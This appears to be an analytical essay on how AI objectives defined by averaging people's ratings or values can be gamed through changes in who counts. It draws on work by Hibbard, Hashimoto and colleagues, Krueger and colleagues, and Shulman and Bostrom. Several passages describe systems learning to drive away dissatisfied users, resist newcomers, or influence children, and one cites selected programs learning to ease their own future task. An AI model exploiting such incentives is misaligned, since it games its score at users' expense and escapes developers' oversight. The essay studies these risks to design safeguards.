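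The same thing can happen to a target based on values. If 60 of 100 members support a practice and the system needs two-thirds support before it may help, it reaches that threshold when 10 opponents leave, because 60 of the remaining 90 are supporters. In the village with the mine, the company set out to alter the electorate, but an AI system can change a population without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score.

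A fixed roster would remove the reward, since the 20 people who quit would still count at 20 each and the mean would stay at 62. But it would also permanently exclude newcomers. The developer needs a roster that admits newcomers without rewarding the system for influencing who joins.

### Hibbard's rules for births and deaths

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, tries to write such a roster into the objective of a very capable AI system. His imagined system learns a detailed model of every living person. To judge a possible future, it lets each modelled person explore that future and rate it from 0 to 1, then acts to maximize the average rating. Hibbard accepts that no computer could calculate this exactly, but his questions about membership arise for any system whose score is an average over people.

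Hibbard counts only the people alive when the system makes a decision, even if it is judging a distant future. Suppose three people rate the best available future at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, an average of 0.6. If the system counted whoever would exist in that future, it could create seven people who rate everything at 1 and bring the average to 0.88. When only the people alive now count, creating new people this way doesn't raise the average. For a similar reason, Hibbard uses people's present values. A system that used their future values could gain by making people easier to please.

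This works for any single decision. Its cost is that people not yet born matter only as far as living people care about them.

Deaths are harder to handle, because the system could gain by killing someone who gives a low rating. If it dropped the person who gave 0.1 from the average when she died, the average would rise to 0.85. Hibbard therefore keeps her in the set and scores her at zero if the model predicts that she will be dead when the system collects her rating, which lowers the average to 0.57. Once she has died, her score stays at zero whatever the system does, so it doesn't affect later choices.

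The rule protects dissatisfied people least, because their ratings add the least to the total. If the woman's death freed up her house and raised the other two ratings to 0.95 and 0.9, the total would still rise from 1.8 to 1.85. Hibbard's final formula makes this less likely by passing each rating through a curve that gives more weight to improvements for people with low ratings. With a square root curve, for example, the total would fall from 2.16 to 1.92. Someone who rated the future at exactly zero would still have no protection.

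Hibbard also considered having the system raise only the lowest rating, in the spirit of John Rawls's theory of justice. But once anyone died, that person's zero would always be the lowest rating, so nothing the system did could improve its score. Leaving the dead out of the calculation would again reward the system for killing.

Scoring death at zero also treats every death as the worst possible outcome. A dying man may prefer to stop treatment, but a system that scored his death at zero might keep him in hospital against his wishes. The problem is worse with users who quit, because people often have good reasons to leave a product.

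| How the developer counts the 20 users who quit | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 72.5 |
| At their last rating of 20 | 62 |
| At zero | 58 |

Counting users who leave as zeros would penalize the assistant for driving people away, but it would also reward the assistant for making accounts hard to cancel. Keeping each departed user's last rating is more neutral and probably better for users, though it leaves a smaller loophole. If a user's rating is falling from 50 towards 20, the assistant scores higher if she quits today than if she stays while her rating falls.

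Hibbard also wants the system's objective to change as humanity does. He thinks people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve humanity's old values, and he asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. However, a system that serves the current population may have reason to resist changes to that population, since later members may want something else. His design therefore updates the objective periodically, whether or not doing so serves the current objective.

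This stops the system from deciding whether to update, but the system can still influence the result. Suppose 60 of 100 members want to keep a valley wild and 40 want to build houses there. If next year's newcomers will probably create a majority for houses, a system serving the present members has reason to discourage them from moving in. Hibbard also proposes a design in which the system models itself, partly to prevent conflicts between its objective and how that objective is defined.

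Hibbard suggests that existing members of the set could decide by consensus whom to count as human. He has in mind beings created by novel means, and the rule would stop an AI system from adding its own creations to the set. It would work badly for ordinary births, because if consensus means that everyone must agree, one bigot could keep out a minority's children, and the people left out would have no say in the decision. Automatic admission at birth is much safer. Hibbard concedes that trusting humanity's collective judgement is risky, and notes that the Nazis came to power in a democracy.

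### Driving people away by accident

Even a system that gains nothing from departures can cause them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that repeatedly retrain on whoever still uses them. In their model, each group of users changes in size like this:

next round's users = this round's users × share who stay + new arrivals

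When a service makes more mistakes for a group of users, a smaller share of that group stays. In one simulation, two groups each gained 1,000 new users a round, and the share of each group that left equalled the service's error rate for that group. The service began with similar, high accuracy for both groups. By chance, it then received slightly fewer examples from one of them. Retraining made the service better for the other group and worse for the group with fewer examples, so more of that group left. After 500 rounds, the training data contained almost nobody from that group.

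The formula shows why equal recruitment does not prevent this. If two groups each gain 1,000 users a round, one that loses 2 percent of its members each round settles at 50,000 people, while one that loses half settles at 2,000.

Another example from Hashimoto and colleagues is closer to an alignment target. Half the users want a service set at −1 and half want it at 1, and the service always uses the average of its current users' preferences. Users are more likely to leave the further the setting is from what they want. With equal groups, the setting is 0 and about 37 percent of each group stay for the next round. If one group grows to 60 percent of users, the setting moves towards it by 0.2, and 53 percent of the larger group stay, compared with 24 percent of the smaller one. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the equal split is unstable, so any small lead grows until the service caters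 almost entirely to one group.

Suppose the two groups disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion. A developer who followed the average user's views would see users become more united and more satisfied, even if the country stayed evenly split. The developer could easily mistake this for a growing consensus.

The researchers also tested their ideas on people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained ten versions on tweets, varying the training method and the share of tweets in African-American English. Each of 1,000 participants retyped ten tweets, in either African-American English or standard American English, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the software.

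Ordinary training served speakers of the minority dialect less well. The alternative, *distributionally robust optimisation*, gives extra weight to the examples a model handles worst and doesn't require information about who belongs to which group. It raised median satisfaction among minority-dialect speakers from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 70 to 85 percent, but served the majority slightly less well.

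The experiment shows that a training method can affect whether people say they would leave, but it does not show a real user base shrinking. The researchers assigned the dialects, so participants were not necessarily typing as they normally would, and the later rounds were simulations based on their answers.

The remedy is also less attractive for values than for typing. Giving extra weight to the users whom the system serves worst helps people with an unusual dialect, but applied to moral opinions it would give dissenters more than an equal say. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary could create a group that looks just like a badly served minority. Someone might therefore shift a chatbot towards their own views by complaining from a few thousand fake accounts.

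Rules that look fair at each step can still make a group shrink over time, according to *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019). If people leave because the system serves them badly, the remedy is to serve each group equally well, so that the groups lose members at the same rate and their relative sizes come to depend on who arrives. But if the groups disagree on a moral question, serving them equally well may mean that the system stays halfway between their views even after most of the constituency has moved to one side.

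*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models competing services that each learn only from the people who choose them. People sometimes choose the service they habitually prefer and sometimes the one that serves them best. Narang and colleagues prove that when habit decides at least half the choices, a service can end up arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though a single model could have served everyone well. The proof does not show that such markets are common. In experiments with film ratings, census records and product reviews, some models also got stuck with poor accuracy.

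Their solution is for a service to query its competitors' models about the people who do not use it. This works if the competitors are reliable, for example if one is a market leader known to perform well. A developer interested in values can more simply survey people who do not use its product. If 70 percent of one chatbot's users support a practice and only 30 percent of an equally popular rival's users do, neither company can learn from its own users that the public is evenly split.

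### When a system learns that departures pay

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a system would learn to exploit its influence over its users. They considered a news recommender whose developer judges it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its existing users, by changing what they like, or by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. Changing what users like amounts to conversion, and driving some of them away causes turnover.

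Their simplest test involves no users. A program predicts two random numbers each round, and the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes easier to predict in the next round. The program can therefore make its later task easier by giving a worse answer now, much as a recommender might by annoying an unpredictable reader until they leave.

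Programs trained in the ordinary way ignored this opportunity. The researchers then trained many programs together, regularly replacing the worst 20 percent with altered copies of the best 20 percent. In large groups, the programs often learned to exploit it. The measure of success had not changed, but selection had favoured programs that happened to make their own future easier.

This matters for developers who think they have removed the incentive by training a system only on the quality of single answers. A company might test 20 versions of a chatbot and keep those with the happiest users after three months. It would then be selecting over a longer period, and could keep a version that drove dissatisfied users away. The company would discover this if it followed up with the people who quit.

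The researchers also simulated a small news recommender. Readers became more likely to return if the top story interested them and less likely if it didn't. Seeing a topic always increased a reader's interest in it. After a few hundred steps, the user base had typically shrunk to one type of reader. Selection among recommenders made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the user base and the readers' interests change faster. This faster change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that weak systems may be a poor guide to what stronger ones will do.

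Krueger and colleagues built the departures into the simulation, so it cannot show how often real recommenders lose users this way. It does show that changing the training procedure can make the effect larger. They tried to prevent this by rotating the programs through separate copies of the environment, so none would benefit from its own earlier influence. Rotation largely worked in the simple tests, but not in the news simulation.

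### A generation that grows up with AI assistants

A developer can notice when users quit, but a system's influence on children is much harder to notice, because children have no earlier adult views to compare with their later ones.

In the 100-person population, 32 of the 40 joiners support the practice. Suppose all the joiners grew up with an AI assistant, and only 24 of them would have supported the practice without it. Support would have risen from 50 to 62 percent without the assistant, instead of to 70, so the assistant caused 8 of the 20 points. Surveys that followed the same people would show no changed minds, and the developer would attribute the whole rise to replacement. If the assistant had instead persuaded eight adults who stayed throughout, the surveys would have shown the change as conversion, and the developer could have asked those adults about it.

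A rolling roster then feeds this influence back into the system. Suppose each generation's support is a weighted average, with 70 percent of the weight on what support would have been without AI and 30 percent on the level the assistant favours. Suppose also that support without AI would always be 50 percent. If a mistake sets the assistant at 90 percent, the next generation's support is 62 percent. If the developer then sets the assistant to match that generation, support in the following generation is 53.6 percent, so the mistake's effect fades.

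A lasting bias has a lasting effect on support. If the assistant always leans 10 points above the support the developer measures, support settles at about 54 percent. With the same bias, if the assistant accounted for 80 percent of each generation's views, support would settle at 90 percent. A developer could therefore tolerate small biases only if AI had little influence on the young.

Nobody yet knows how large that influence is. Researchers have not measured the effects on a whole cohort, partly because it is too early. A child who was ten when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is only about fourteen in late 2026. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a fake news story makes people more likely to think it accurate, but believing one story is very different from acquiring a set of values. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively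 suggest that important norms may be fragile in the face of culture shaped by AI, propaganda and indoctrination, but they do not estimate the effect.

An indirect reason for concern is that, if Inglehart's theory applies here, an assistant could influence teenagers more than it influences their parents, and the effect could last for decades.

Researchers could learn more by giving some schools an assistant a few years before others and following the pupils into adulthood. They could also compare pupils whose assistants answer moral questions differently. But pupils in different schools talk to one another, so even a careful experiment might underestimate the effect.

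Parents and teachers also shape children's values, and a person's vote counts in full even if she agrees with her mother. But parents disagree with one another, whereas one assistant may give similar answers to millions of children. Parents also don't set their own values by surveying their children, while for an AI system with a rolling roster, the children's answers help determine what it tells the next generation. These differences are a reason to watch for bias in the assistant, but they don't justify counting young people's values for less.

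### Counting AI systems as members

Some AI systems might one day have interests that matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would happen if such digital minds also had political rights. Anyone with enough hardware could copy one quickly, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. Under ordinary democratic principles, they would then have political control.

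Suppose 1,000 people vote 600 to 400 against a proposal. A digital mind that also has a vote supports the proposal and makes 300 copies of itself. If each copy has a vote, the proposal passes by 701 to 600. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would probably change their constitutions to stop people winning elections with "voting-clones". One option is for the original and its copies to share one vote, in which case the proposal would fail by 600 to 401.

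Sharing a vote among copies works only if officials can tell which minds are copies. A company could build 300 minds that all support its proposal but differ slightly, so that none is a duplicate of another. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. Vote-sharing could also become unfair over time, because two copies that have led separate lives for 20 years may disagree about nearly everything but would still have only half a vote each.

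Limiting the number of minds would not prevent rapid turnover, either. Shulman and Bostrom note that an owner could delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with the newest edition, and that economic pressure might make this very common. A software update could replace all 1,000 members of a digital population with minds that held different values, without changing the population's size. If the AI system used a rolling roster, its target could then change completely overnight.

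AI agents already come and go quickly. *Form Without Function* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the number active each day rose from roughly 200 to more than 15,000. Of the 53,809 agents active enough to study, 92.7 percent had stopped posting before the end of a 40-day window. These agents may not have any interests that matter morally, but if a developer had treated them as a constituency, almost all of its members would have disappeared within six weeks.

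Limiting the voting power of copies can remove the incentive to make them in order to win a vote, without implying that their suffering matters less. The limit may still seem unfair, because the children of large families get full votes, and Shulman and Bostrom themselves hold that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist. But parents who wanted to win a vote by having children would have to wait about 18 years, and the children might disagree with them, whereas someone who can copy a mind knows how the copies will vote and can have them ready the same day.

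Shulman and Bostrom also suggest protecting humans by creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve human rights and institutions. This might work, but it would mean engineering an electorate as deliberately as the mining company did. They acknowledge the difficulty and compare creating such minds to genetically engineering children to hold particular attitudes.

### Following turnover the system did not cause

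A developer who wants to follow only independent turnover has to separate it from the system's own effects. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, express the difference in a formula:

data at time t = (1 − α) × the part that responds to the system + α × the part that changes independently

Here α is the independent part's share of the data, and it can vary over time. Lee and Zrnic want predictions to remain accurate, so their model must track both parts. They show that retraining on recent data works well when independent change is gradual and the response to the system is not too strong. But an accurate prediction of what people want may not be a good target, because it includes whatever the system made them want.

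Suppose a survey finds 62 percent support for a practice, and support is 80 percent in the part of the data that responds to the system. If that part makes up 40 percent of the data, support in the independent part must be 50 percent. If it makes up only 10 percent, independent support must be 60 percent. The developer cannot tell from the survey which is right, and needs evidence from people whom the system has hardly reached, such as those who never used it or who live where it arrived later. These people may differ from users in other ways. There will also be fewer of them as AI spreads, so developers should start collecting this evidence early.

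The membership list should also come from outside the system. A register of births and deaths is much harder for a chatbot to influence than a log of active accounts. Before the system acts, the developer can fix the list of people whose ratings will determine its score, and keep tracking them even if they quit. Newcomers can join the list for the next round. The developer should apply the same rule when choosing between versions of the system, or that choice could bring back the incentive that training had removed.

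The developer need not exclude everyone whose presence the system affected. If an AI system gets better at detecting cancer, more old people will survive, and the population's average values may shift towards theirs. The system caused that shift, but the survivors are members of the population and should count in full. The developer only has to make sure that the system gains nothing from having some patients survive rather than others. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about influence on people's preferences. They would remove a system's incentive to change what people want, but would not give it an incentive to keep people as they are, since people also change in response to good arguments and evidence.
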